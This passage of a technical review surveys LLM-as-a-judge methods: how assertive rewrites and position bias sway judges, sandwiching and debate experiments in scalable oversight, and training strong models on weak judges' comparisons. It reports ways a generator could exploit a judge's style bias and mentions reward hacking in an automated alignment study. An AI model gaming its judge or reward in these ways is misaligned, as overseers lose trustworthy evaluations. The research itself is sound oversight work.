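Tripathi and colleagues showed how a system could exploit this. They ranked the six models in MT-Bench, had another model make the three lowest-ranked models' answers more assertive, and ranked all six again. When Llama 3.3 70B compared the answers, GPT-3.5, Alpaca 13B and LLaMA 13B rose considerably. The rankings based on grades moved less, but they were inaccurate to begin with, since they placed GPT-4, the strongest of the six, in the bottom three.

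That was a single edit, made without feedback from the judge. Training a generator to win the judge's comparisons would apply much more optimisation pressure, because it would reinforce whatever features win. In the formula, the judge's preference for an answer rises by $k$ for each unit of quality and by $w$ for each unit of style. If style is as easy to improve as quality, training will favour style whenever $w$ is greater than $k$.

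This is most likely when the generator is stronger than the judge. A strong generator makes fewer obvious mistakes, so more of its remaining mistakes are ones the judge can't detect, which lowers $k$. It can also write a wrong answer that is as clear and confident as a right one, so the judge can no longer rely on polish as a sign of quality. Tripathi and colleagues point to earlier evidence that training on human feedback can make models more persuasive without making them more correct. Neither they nor Jeong and colleagues trained a generator against the judge, so neither study measures how large the effect would become.

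*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found that phrases optimised to get a better verdict from a judge worked considerably better when the judge graded outputs than when it compared them, so grading isn't a general defence against optimised text.

### What showing both orders can fix

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. The usual remedy, order balancing, is to show each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. Let $v$ measure how strongly a verdict favours whichever answer comes first. If $q$ is the judge's preference for answer A over answer B, and $b$ now stands for its preference for the first position, then

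$$v_{AB} = q + b, \qquad v_{BA} = -q + b$$

Half the difference between the two verdicts is $q$, and half their sum is $b$. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) used this method on three judges and found that DeepSeek and Qwen favoured the second position, while Nemotron favoured the first.

A judge that usually calls a tie between identical answers can still have a position bias. DeepSeek correctly called a tie on 95.8% of identical pairs, and Nemotron on 42.3%. Both then chose the best of four responses in a tournament where each comparison showed the earlier-listed response first. Nemotron picked the first response listed for 67.5% of prompts, and DeepSeek picked the last for 44.6%. Without position bias, each figure should have been about 25%.

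Experimenters combine the verdicts from the two orders in different ways. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) records conflicting verdicts as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) separately reports the pairs whose verdict changed with the order, so that readers can see how many comparisons the judge couldn't resolve. It also counts the two orders as one observation, because treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size.

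When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, calling the result a tie can discard useful information. Suppose a judge gives diagnosis A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and a 40% chance when B comes first. It picks whichever diagnosis comes first, but its average chance for A is 65%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that combining the two orders before choosing a winner gave 73.1% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 56.7% for choosing a winner in each order and then combining the verdicts. Much of this gain may come from resolving ties. Squared error, which normally penalises a tie less than a wrong verdict, was slightly worse when the orders were combined first (0.265 against 0.240).

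A strong position bias can also make a judge look less discerning than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) describes a judge that chose the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts when it saw the same pairs in both orders. Recording conflicts as ties would leave almost nothing but ties. A statistical model can instead estimate the judge's position bias along with its sensitivity to quality. If the model leaves out position, the sensitivity it estimates for close pairs is roughly

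$$\gamma\,(1 - p^2)$$

where $\gamma$ is the judge's true sensitivity and $p$ is the difference between how often it picks the first and the second of two equally good responses. A judge that splits them 75% to 25% has $p = 0.5$ and seems to have three-quarters of its true sensitivity. At 99% to 1%, it seems to have only 4%. This can change the ranking of the systems too. On MT-Bench, a model without a position term put Claude-v1 first, while a model that included one put GPT-4 first, as human voters had.

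Order balancing removes position bias completely only if both answers gain equally from coming first. If A gains more than B, half of the difference remains in the estimate of $q$ and looks like a preference for A. This could happen in practice, because the first-position advantage that Anand measured varied widely between systems.

Balancing the order doesn't remove a judge's bias toward style, because an answer is just as long or confident in either position. The judge's preference for such answers is part of $q$, so the two verdicts agree and the result looks reliable. Tripathi and colleagues combined both orders in every comparison, and the judges still switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time. An operator can run the same test on a new judge by changing the tone of the losing answers but not the content. If this reverses many verdicts, swapping the order won't help, and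 the operator can try PRePair or separate grades instead.

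## Testing judges on questions only experts can check

Experimenters can test whether a judge's verdicts are stable by swapping the order of two answers or changing the tone of the losing one, but they need someone who knows more than the judge to check whether the verdicts are right. There may be no such person for the most capable future systems, so researchers practise on questions that experts can still answer, and bring the experts in only at the end to check the judge's verdicts.

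### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3. The model had more information about illness than the strangers one might ask on Reddit, but by default it imitated a random internet user. The problem was how to get its best advice when the people overseeing it had less information than it did.

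*Sandwiching* puts a model between people who are less capable than it at a task and people who are more capable. Experts first train a model with their own demonstrations and feedback. Non-experts then try to match the result by some other process. Cotra suggested having people who can't program oversee a coding model, or people who barely know French oversee a translation model. In a reply under the post, she agreed that the experts and their data should play no part in the non-experts' training process.

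Cotra also expected practical details to matter, including the exact type of question that judges answer. Whether judges grade or compare outputs is one such detail. The experiments described here mostly varied the help that judges received, so they provide much more evidence about the effects of help than about the effects of the question type.

### People choosing among four answers

The first sandwiching experiment used human judges. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) asked people to answer multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each.

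The researchers simplified Cotra's proposal by letting participants talk to the assistant but not train it, and by using existing answer keys instead of experts. For each question, participants chose one of four options and stated their confidence. The table shows accuracy for four participants per task, who each answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
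|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the assistant did about 10 points better than the assistant alone, but they sometimes believed its false claims. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote had the highest possible confidence, they were right only 81% of the time.

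The result has two caveats. The researchers excluded a fifth member from each of the two groups because these people scored 84% and 89% without help, and sandwiching requires people who know less than the model. Excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the assistant doesn't help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which someone overseeing a model on unsolved problems could not do.

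Several MMLU participants found it useful to start a new conversation for each option and ask the assistant whether that option was true or false. One wrote that this kept the assistant from inventing context to support an answer. In effect, the assistant graded the options one at a time and the person then chose among them, much as a judge does in PRePair. Bowman and colleagues report this strategy from participants' notes and didn't measure how much it helped.

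Accuracy at choosing among four options can't be compared directly with accuracy at grading each option pass/fail. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, while someone grading each option alone could reject all of them and be right 75% of the time, almost the same as the 75.4% participants achieved by choosing.

### Weak models choosing between two answers

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used models in place of people. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for answers, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The researchers took 128 questions from each of nine datasets and paired each question with one right and one wrong answer.

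They compared three main procedures:

- In the baseline, the judge answered the question without help.
- In *consultancy*, one model argued for an answer and the judge questioned it. The researchers assigned it the right answer half the time.
- In *debate*, two models argued for opposite answers.

Debate was more accurate than consultancy, but consultancy is a weak comparison because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate did much less well against the baseline. The table shows the results on "closed" questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, where the judge had the same information as the debaters.

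| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

On questions about an article that only the debaters could read, debate beat the baseline for every judge except Gemma 7B. Giving the judge the article worked even better.

Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, picked the wrong side. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other argument. These errors are answer-specific, so comparison doesn't cancel them.

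In all three procedures, the judge sees both answers and has to reply with "1" or "2", but the prompts are worded differently. The baseline prompt asks which answer is most likely to be correct, and the debate prompt asks which debater is correct. The consultancy prompt tells the judge to determine whether the consultant is correct, which sounds like grading.

### Rejecting one answer by choosing the other

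Suppose the small model is judging two diagnoses of a database problem and is told that exactly one is right. One blames a damaged index, but the model can see that the table has no index. It can then accept the other diagnosis, which blames retried writes, without knowing how the driver handles retries. It would need that knowledge to grade the retry diagnosis alone.

The signal-detection model shows that this holds generally. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the judge's evidence that each answer is right, measured so that it averages $d'/2$ for right answers and $-d'/2$ for wrong ones. If exactly one answer is right, and each is equally likely to be the right one, the log-odds in favour of the first are

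$$\ln\frac{P(\text{first right, second wrong})}{P(\text{first wrong, second right})} = d'(x_1 - x_2)$$

The judge should accept the first answer whenever $x_1 > x_2$. It would use the same rule to pick the better answer, so asking whether the first answer is correct is now the same as asking which answer is correct. If the judge saw only the first answer, and right and wrong answers were equally common, its log-odds that the answer was correct would be $d'x_1$. It would have to decide whether that evidence was strong enough without a second answer for comparison.

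An experiment therefore can't show that comparing is easier than grading if the judge sees both answers in each pair and knows that exactly one is right. A model might respond differently when asked to compare than when asked to grade, but the wording of the prompt would cause that difference.

Accuracies from these experiments also include the advantage of forced choice. In the signal-detection model, a judge that chooses correctly between two answers 80% of the time would give correct pass/fail verdicts only about 72% of the time. Kenton and colleagues' accuracies are therefore not the rate at which a weak judge would correctly approve or reject a single answer. This doesn't undermine their main comparisons, because the judge had a forced choice in every procedure.

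An operator with two answers from a strong model rarely knows that exactly one is right. Suppose the model is right on 73.7% of questions and its two answers are independent. Then both answers are right on 54% of questions, both are wrong on 7%, and exactly one is right on 39%. In practice, the 39% figure will usually be smaller, because a model tends to get easy questions right twice and hard ones wrong twice.

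### Weak models grading one answer

The 73.7% is Qwen3.5-122B's solve rate on programming problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The judges in that paper did grade in the sense used here. A judge saw a problem and one answer from a stronger model and had to mark the answer correct or incorrect, and rejecting it didn't mean choosing another answer.

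The study used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. Hidden tests or the exact target grid supplied the truth. The judge received one of four things:

1. the answer alone
2. the answer, followed by its author's defence of it
3. the answer and a critic's first statement, which could agree or disagree with it
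4. the answer and a full debate between author and critic

The researchers measured macro-F1 because accuracy would make a judge that approves every answer look better than it is. If 73.7% of the answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 73.7% but a macro-F1 of only 42 out of 100. The third column of the table gives the share of problems that each model solves on its own, and the last two columns give the change in macro-F1.

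| Stronger model and judge | Problems | Solve rates | Debate, compared with the author's defence | Critic's first statement, compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | −1.6 |
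| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and had no significant effect in the last two. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. gpt-oss-20B met neither condition. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself 67% of the time when it saw only the answer, but 16% of the time when it also saw the critic's statement. The researchers treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings.

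The critic helped the weaker judge much more than the stronger one. Given the answer alone, the 35B model reached a macro-F1 of 66.1 and Qwen3.5-122B reached 80.1. With the critic's first statement added, they reached 84.6 and 84.7. This result doesn't test the popular claim that comparing is easier than grading for weaker judges, because both judges were grading a single answer and the gain came from new information about it.

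The study didn't test comparison, but one preliminary experiment came close. The judge read two independent answers to the same programming problem, each with its author's defence, and marked each answer correct or incorrect. Both could be right or both wrong. Qwen3.5-35B scored 69.5 with one author and 71.7 with two, which wasn't a significant difference (p = 0.24). Qwen3-4B scored 69.4 with one and 63.8 with two (p = 0.003). In *MENLO*, by contrast, judges graded better when they saw two responses. The defences may explain the difference, since a second one gave the judge more one-sided argument to read.

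### An experiment that would separate the formats

To find out whether comparing is easier, an experimenter would have one weak judge assess the same answers in both formats, including pairs with no single right answer. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Collect two answers from a stronger model to each of many questions that the judge often gets wrong itself.
2. Have experts, or tests the judge can't see, mark every answer right or wrong on its own.
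3. Keep the pairs with one right answer, the pairs with two and the pairs with none, and don't tell the judge how common each kind is.
4. In the *single arm*, show the judge one answer and have it accept or reject the answer and give a probability that it is right.
5. In the *joint arm*, show both answers and have the judge accept or reject each one, again with probabilities.
6. In the *comparison arm*, show both answers and have the judge pick the better one.
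7. Repeat the whole experiment with a weaker and a stronger judge.

The other rules for a matched test also apply, including both orders and an equal budget of calls.

The joint arm separates the benefit of seeing a second answer from the benefit of being asked to choose. An optional fourth arm could repeat the comparisons on pairs with one right answer, after telling the judge that exactly one is right. Any improvement would show how much the judge gains from eliminating the other answer.

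On pairs with one right answer, the experimenter should compare the accuracy of the choices with how often the single arm gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, counting ties as half. Comparing the choices with the accept/reject verdicts would be unfair because of the forced-choice advantage.

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Choices identify the right answer more often than the single arm's probabilities do | Comparing, because the judge discerns more with both answers in view |
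| Choices do no better than those probabilities | Grading, because the operator can rank answers by their grades and still reject them |
| The joint arm's probabilities do as well as the choices | Showing two answers but asking for a verdict on each |
| The single arm's probabilities do better than the choices | Grading, because the second answer distracts the judge |
| The lead of the choices over the probabilities is larger for the weaker judge | The popular claim that weak judges gain most from comparing |

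Pairs with two wrong answers matter most when the operator has to approve something. If the strong model is right with probability $p$, the judge picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability $a$, and the two answers are independent, the winner is right with probability

$$p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$$

Suppose a judge picks the right answer in 76% of pairs where exactly one answer is right ($a = 0.76$). Across all pairs, its pick is right 84% of the time when the share of right answers, $p$, is 0.737, but only 28% of the time when $p$ is 0.2. At $p = 0.2$, both answers are wrong in 64% of pairs, and the judge still has to pick one. A judge with the same sensitivity gives correct pass/fail verdicts on single answers 69% of the time, so it would reject both answers in about 48% of the pairs where both are wrong if its errors were independent. The experimenter should therefore also report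 how often comparison and grading would each lead an operator to use a right answer, a wrong one or none.

The prompts need as much care as the pairs. Elasky and colleagues removed four instructions from their judge prompt, including one to treat the author's defence as biased. When the judges saw only the answer, this change raised macro-F1 by 8.5 points for Qwen3.5-35B and lowered it by 6.9 points for gpt-oss-20B. Changes of that size could hide or create a difference between the formats, so the experimenter should use a separate set of questions to choose the best prompt for each arm.

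Sandwiching experiments have often been too small for this purpose. Let $f$ be the share of mixed pairs on which one format is right and the other wrong, and $\delta$ the true difference in their accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{f} + 0.84\sqrt{f - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

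mixed pairs, each from a different question. If $f$ is 0.25 and the difference is 5 points, that is about 780 pairs. At 39% mixed pairs, it would take about 2,000 questions and 4,000 checked answers. Bowman and colleagues used 100 questions per condition in each task, and Kenton and colleagues 128 per dataset. Automatic tests would make the larger number affordable for code, but expert checking would be expensive.

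Some existing experiments supply parts of the design. Whitehouse and colleagues tested both comparison and grading on the same answers, but every pair had exactly one right answer. Remeli and Hardt's data include pairs with two, one or no right answers, but they used the verdicts to rank systems. Scoring the individual verdicts on pairs with one right answer would test the formats more directly, although binary grades without probabilities would leave many ties. Elasky and colleagues' two-author experiment already records the answers, whether each is correct, and a verdict on each. Repeating it without the defences, and adding a call that asks which answer is better, would supply the joint arm and the comparison arm.

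## Training a stronger model on a weaker judge's comparisons

An operator can also use a weak judge's verdicts to train the stronger model. The judge might compare ten thousand pairs of database diagnoses, and the operator would then train the strong model to favour the winners. The result depends on what the strong model learns from these labels, not only on how often the judge was right. A model that already knows a lot about databases may learn the general aim and ignore many of the judge's mistakes, or it may learn the mistakes too.

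### Performance gap recovered

*Weak-to-strong training* means training a stronger model on labels from a weaker one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how well it works in three steps:

1. Train a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and measure its accuracy.
2. Have it label new examples, train a strong model (the student) on those labels, and measure the student's accuracy.
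3. Train another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right on 60% of test pairs, the student on 66% and the ceiling model on 80%, the student has closed 6 points of a 20-point gap, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 30%. EleutherAI's *Weak to Strong* notes that a student that copies its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, has a PGR of 0.

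A ratio like this is hard to compare across tasks, because the same 3-point gain by the student closes 50% of a 6-point gap but 10% of a 30-point gap.

### Low recovery on comparisons, for unclear reasons

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. Only reward modelling used comparisons as labels. In that task, the model learns to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people prefer.

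| Task | What a label says | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Which of two classes an item belongs to | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps |
| Reward modelling | Which response people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

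Jan Leike, one of the researchers, said in a 2024 talk that the reward-modelling results were the ones he really cared about. In Leike (2024), *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he treats them as some evidence that training on human preferences won't keep working once models are smarter than the people labelling their outputs. He adds that this is an argument by analogy, because people differ from small models.

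These results don't show that weak comparisons make worse training labels than weak grades, because the tasks differ in much more than their format. The strong models had probably already seen questions like those in the language datasets, and human preferences are noisier than the answer to a science question. Recovery also fell to nearly zero on chess with the smallest supervisors, even though chess labels aren't comparisons. Burns and colleagues list the cause of the difference between the language datasets and reward modelling as an open question.

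One of the paper's experiments suggests that the comparison format is at most part of the cause, because recovery on reward modelling improved even though the labels were still weak comparisons. Before training the student on those labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the responses, ignoring which ones people preferred. This raised recovery by 10 to 20 percentage points. Also stopping the training at the best moment, which requires the correct labels, brought recovery to 30–40%, close to the results on the other tasks.

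On the language datasets, adding a *confidence loss* helped most. It rewards the student for making confident predictions even when they contradict the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

More recent work recovered almost the whole gap on a set of chat preferences, with a 0.5B supervisor and a 4B student. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and a group of Claude agents then reached 97% in five more. The result needs caution because Anthropic's technical report mentions unanticipated reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task as intended), and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

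### Labels from a very small model

In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) got good results from OPT-125M, a labeller with only 125 million parameters. They used about 100,000 pairs of assistant responses in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful and harmless one. They trained OPT-125M on the human choices for half of the pairs and had it label the other half. They then trained larger models on its labels, and copies of those models on the human labels for the same pairs.

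The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a model more likely to write the chosen response and less likely to write the rejected one than it was before training. A separate reward model then scored each student's responses.

| Student | Weak labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT-2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT-13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |

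A larger labeller made little difference. The 1.3B student scored 4.78 with labels from a model of its own size and 4.91 with labels from Llama 3 8B. It scored 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which was given instructions but not trained on the human choices.

The small model's labels worked well even though they matched the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. Tao and Li explain this partly by the quality of the human labels. When the two labels disagreed, the reward model scored the small model's choice higher 44.3% of the time. By the reward model's scores, the human labels were therefore right only about 4.5 percentage points more often across all pairs, since $0.394 \times (0.557 - 0.443) = 0.045$. The disagreements were also mostly about pairs with similar scores. The small model's choice scored an average of 2.27 points higher than the other response where the labels agreed, and 0.36 points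 lower where they didn't.

Another result suggests that the comparisons produced only part of the improvement. The researchers trained a student using only the pairs on which the small model had disagreed with the humans. It scored 4.01, compared with about 2.2 before any training, even though the responses it learned to prefer were slightly worse on average than the ones it learned to avoid. The procedure first trains each student to imitate the chosen responses, which were still much better than what the untrained student wrote. Imitation could therefore account for much of this gain, and for some of the gain in the main results.

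Burns and colleagues tested how often the student predicted human choices, while Tao and Li tested how well it wrote, so their findings may not conflict, although Tao and Li present them as contrary. A student that has learned to get close pairs wrong will predict human choices less accurately but may write almost as well. Tao and Li also scored the writing with a reward model that could share some of the small model's preferences. When GPT-4 judged responses to 100 prompts instead, students trained on weak labels won about as often as those trained on human labels. This supports the claim that weak labels are as good as human labels more than the claim that they are better.

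### Learning from two weak answers

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning to prefer one answer to another, even if it could already write something better than both. The model learns from the difference, or delta, between the two answers. In their experiments, the answers themselves came from weak models.

The researchers first tested this with bold section headings, which are easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs in which both responses had three headings left it almost unchanged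 at 6.1. The model could learn from the comparisons whether to use more or fewer headings, but not how many to use.

The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. The researchers took responses from two small models and always labelled the larger model's response as better.

| Preference data | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
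| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The original data contained responses from models as large as 72B, scored by GPT-4o. The 3B Qwen model that wrote the preferred responses in the best new dataset scores 57.5 on the same benchmarks. In a separate test on eight benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9 before training, 56.1 after imitating the preferred responses from weaker models, and 64.5 after learning to prefer those responses to worse ones.

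Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simple classifier. Treat each model as a direction in space, represented by a vector of length 1, and let $\theta^*$ be the direction of a perfect model. The better teacher $\theta_c$ and the worse teacher $\theta_r$ each point partly in that direction and partly elsewhere:

$$\theta_c = \alpha_c\,\theta^* + \varepsilon_c, \qquad \theta_r = \alpha_r\,\theta^* + \varepsilon_r$$

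Here $\alpha$ measures how good a teacher is, and $\varepsilon$ is its error. Training the student to prefer the first teacher's answers moves it along the difference between the two:

$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_r)$$

The first part points towards the perfect model whenever $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, however bad both teachers are. Any error they share cancels, as a judge's shared error does when it compares two answers. If the student has quality $\alpha_0$ and error $\varepsilon_0$, a small step improves it when

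$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle \varepsilon_0,\; \varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_r \rangle$$

The right-hand side is large only if the teachers' remaining errors point in the same direction as the student's. Suppose the teachers have qualities 0.3 and 0.1 and the student has 0.6. The left-hand side is $0.2 \times 0.64 = 0.128$, so the student improves unless the overlap between the errors exceeds about 0.21. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so their overlap is close to zero. But real models learn from similar text and may well share errors, so the assumption that their errors are unrelated is the weakest part of the explanation.

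Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, the student benefited more from training as the difference in quality between the paired models' responses grew, but the benefit levelled off once the difference reached about 0.55. GPT-4o scored quality on a five-point scale. The student got worse when trained to prefer the 72B model's responses to those of the 14B or 32B model.

In these experiments, the researchers labelled the larger model's answer in each pair as the better one, rather than having a weak judge choose. These labels agreed with GPT-4o's scores 80.5% of the time, and using GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar average of 62.9. The results therefore show how much a student can learn when the better answer is already known fairly reliably. They also suggest that the small model could instead compare database diagnoses it can follow, from models at its own level, and the strong model could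 learn from those comparisons. Geng and colleagues mention a version of this, with human labels on human-level answers, but leave it to future work.

### Keeping the pairs the weak model is sure about

If a weak labeller mostly errs on close pairs, leaving those pairs out of training should help. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested this in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, using labellers of 125 million and 500 million parameters. The labeller scores each response, and the difference between the two scores measures its confidence. Training on only the most confident 30% of its labels gave better results than training on all of them or on human labels.

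Their full method keeps every pair but gives it a weight:

$$C = 2\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

where $r_1$ is the higher score. A difference of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.1, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.9. A student trained this way, with a labeller that had seen 20% of the human labels, beat a student trained by ordinary DPO on all of them.

Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences could be due to chance. They again used a reward model to determine which student was better. The method fails if the labeller is confident when it is wrong, as does passing undecided pairs to a stronger judge. If the labeller confidently favours an assertive tone, for example, the weighting will strengthen that bias.

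### Gains that disappear on other data

Students trained on a weaker model's comparisons can do well on test pairs from the same source but fail on pairs from another. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim, using three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The supervisors had 1B and 1.7B parameters, and the students had 8B.

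One Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data was 1.48 points more accurate than its supervisor on that data, but only 0.52 points more accurate on the RAIL dataset. Another student was trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss from Burns and colleagues. It recovered 1,537.5% of the performance gap on PKU-SafeRLHF but was 0.39 points less accurate than its supervisor on Anthropic's data.

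A PGR of 1,537.5% means the student's lead over the supervisor was about 15 times the ceiling model's lead. This happens when the ceiling model is barely more accurate than the supervisor. For example, a student lead of 1.23 points and a ceiling lead of 0.08 points would give this PGR. Anyone reporting PGR should therefore also give the accuracies of the supervisor, student and ceiling model.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the strong model towards features of one dataset and away from more general knowledge it already had. Their method, ANCHOR, penalizes changes in the model's internal representations of responses. For students trained on UltraFeedback, ANCHOR raised the lead over the supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness data from 0.60 to 4.41 points. But one Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on a different dataset ended up 2.61 points behind its supervisor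 on the same test.

The annotators of these datasets also followed different instructions, which could explain part of any accuracy a student loses on a new dataset. The experiment still gives operators a reason to test a trained model on pairs from a source not used in its training.

### Which mistakes ruin the training

Labels with the same error rate can have very different effects. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Yu trained a small network to land the simulated spacecraft using only comparisons. The method started eight flights from the same state and, at each step, compared the remainder of each flight with that of every other. An action's credit was based on its flight's average result in those comparisons, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss.

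Yu then corrupted about 25% of the labels in different ways. The table shows the final score in the simulator, averaged over ten runs. The *critic* is a second model trained on the same comparisons to predict the winner from the two spacecraft's current situations. Subtracting its prediction removes the part of a win that came from already being in a better position.

| Errors in the labels | Without critic | With critic |
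|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Random flips on all pairs alike | 70 | 259 |
| Flips concentrated near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Favouring one position | 250 | 263 |
| Choosing the first option when unsure | 249 | 263 |

If every label has a chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, its average value is multiplied by $1 - 2\varepsilon$. At an error rate of 25%, the signal from every pair is half as strong, but the random variation in the labels is no smaller. Training still moves in the right direction on average, and the critic made it work by removing some of the variation. When errors occur mainly near ties, comparisons between clearly different flights keep almost all of their strength. A preference for one position also averages out if the order of presentation is unrelated to the flights.

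These results are encouraging for a judge that only confuses close pairs. They are less encouraging for a weak judge that overlooks mistakes, because that judge will also get pairs wrong when one answer is much better. The tests also did not include a judge biased towards a style. Such a bias changes what the model learns instead of just weakening the training signal.

### Training with a real judge

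Yu also replaced the artificial labels with ones from a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and added a requirement that the spacecraft finish on the left half of the pad. The judge's instructions stated this requirement, but the simulator's reward does not include it. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked descriptions of the flights still in progress, and the training used the comparisons implied by the ranking.

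| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | On the left, of those that didn't crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own reward | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Perfect comparisons, every 20 steps | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| The judge's comparisons | 27% | 30% | 99% |

The model learned the new requirement from the judge's comparisons in all five runs, but it landed the spacecraft much less often than when trained on perfect comparisons. The five runs also differed widely, with a 95% interval of 32 points either side of the 27%.

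In an earlier attempt, every flight had ended in a crash. Before that attempt, the judge had picked the left landing in 98% of test pairs with one landing on each side. But flights early in training nearly all crash, so the judge mostly had to choose the better of two crashes, which nobody had tested. The descriptions also left out the spacecraft's speed. After Yu added speed and whether the legs were touching the ground, the judge was right on 78% of clearly different crashes, up from 74%. On nearly equal crashes, its accuracy stayed at 53%, little better than guessing.

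Yu attributes the remaining shortfall to those nearly equal crashes. That fits the timing, but errors near ties did almost no harm in the artificial test, where the harm came from errors on clear pairs, so near ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The judge was also wrong on 22% of the clearly different crashes, and early in training there were few other comparisons to make up for those errors.

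Another 43% of the flights ran out of time. Some of these may have been acceptable under the judge's instructions, like the motionless landers in Yu's accuracy test.

An operator should therefore test a judge on the kind of pairs that training will produce first, including pairs in which both outputs fail. For the database task, that means two wrong diagnoses from early in training, one closer to the cause than the other.

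### What these studies varied

None of these studies trained the same student once on a weak judge's grades and once on its comparisons.

| Study | Source of the labels | Did it vary the format? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | Small models | Only by changing the task as well |
| Tao and Li | The higher of two separate scores from a small model | No, comparisons throughout |
| Geng and colleagues | Model size, or GPT-4o's scores | No, comparisons throughout |
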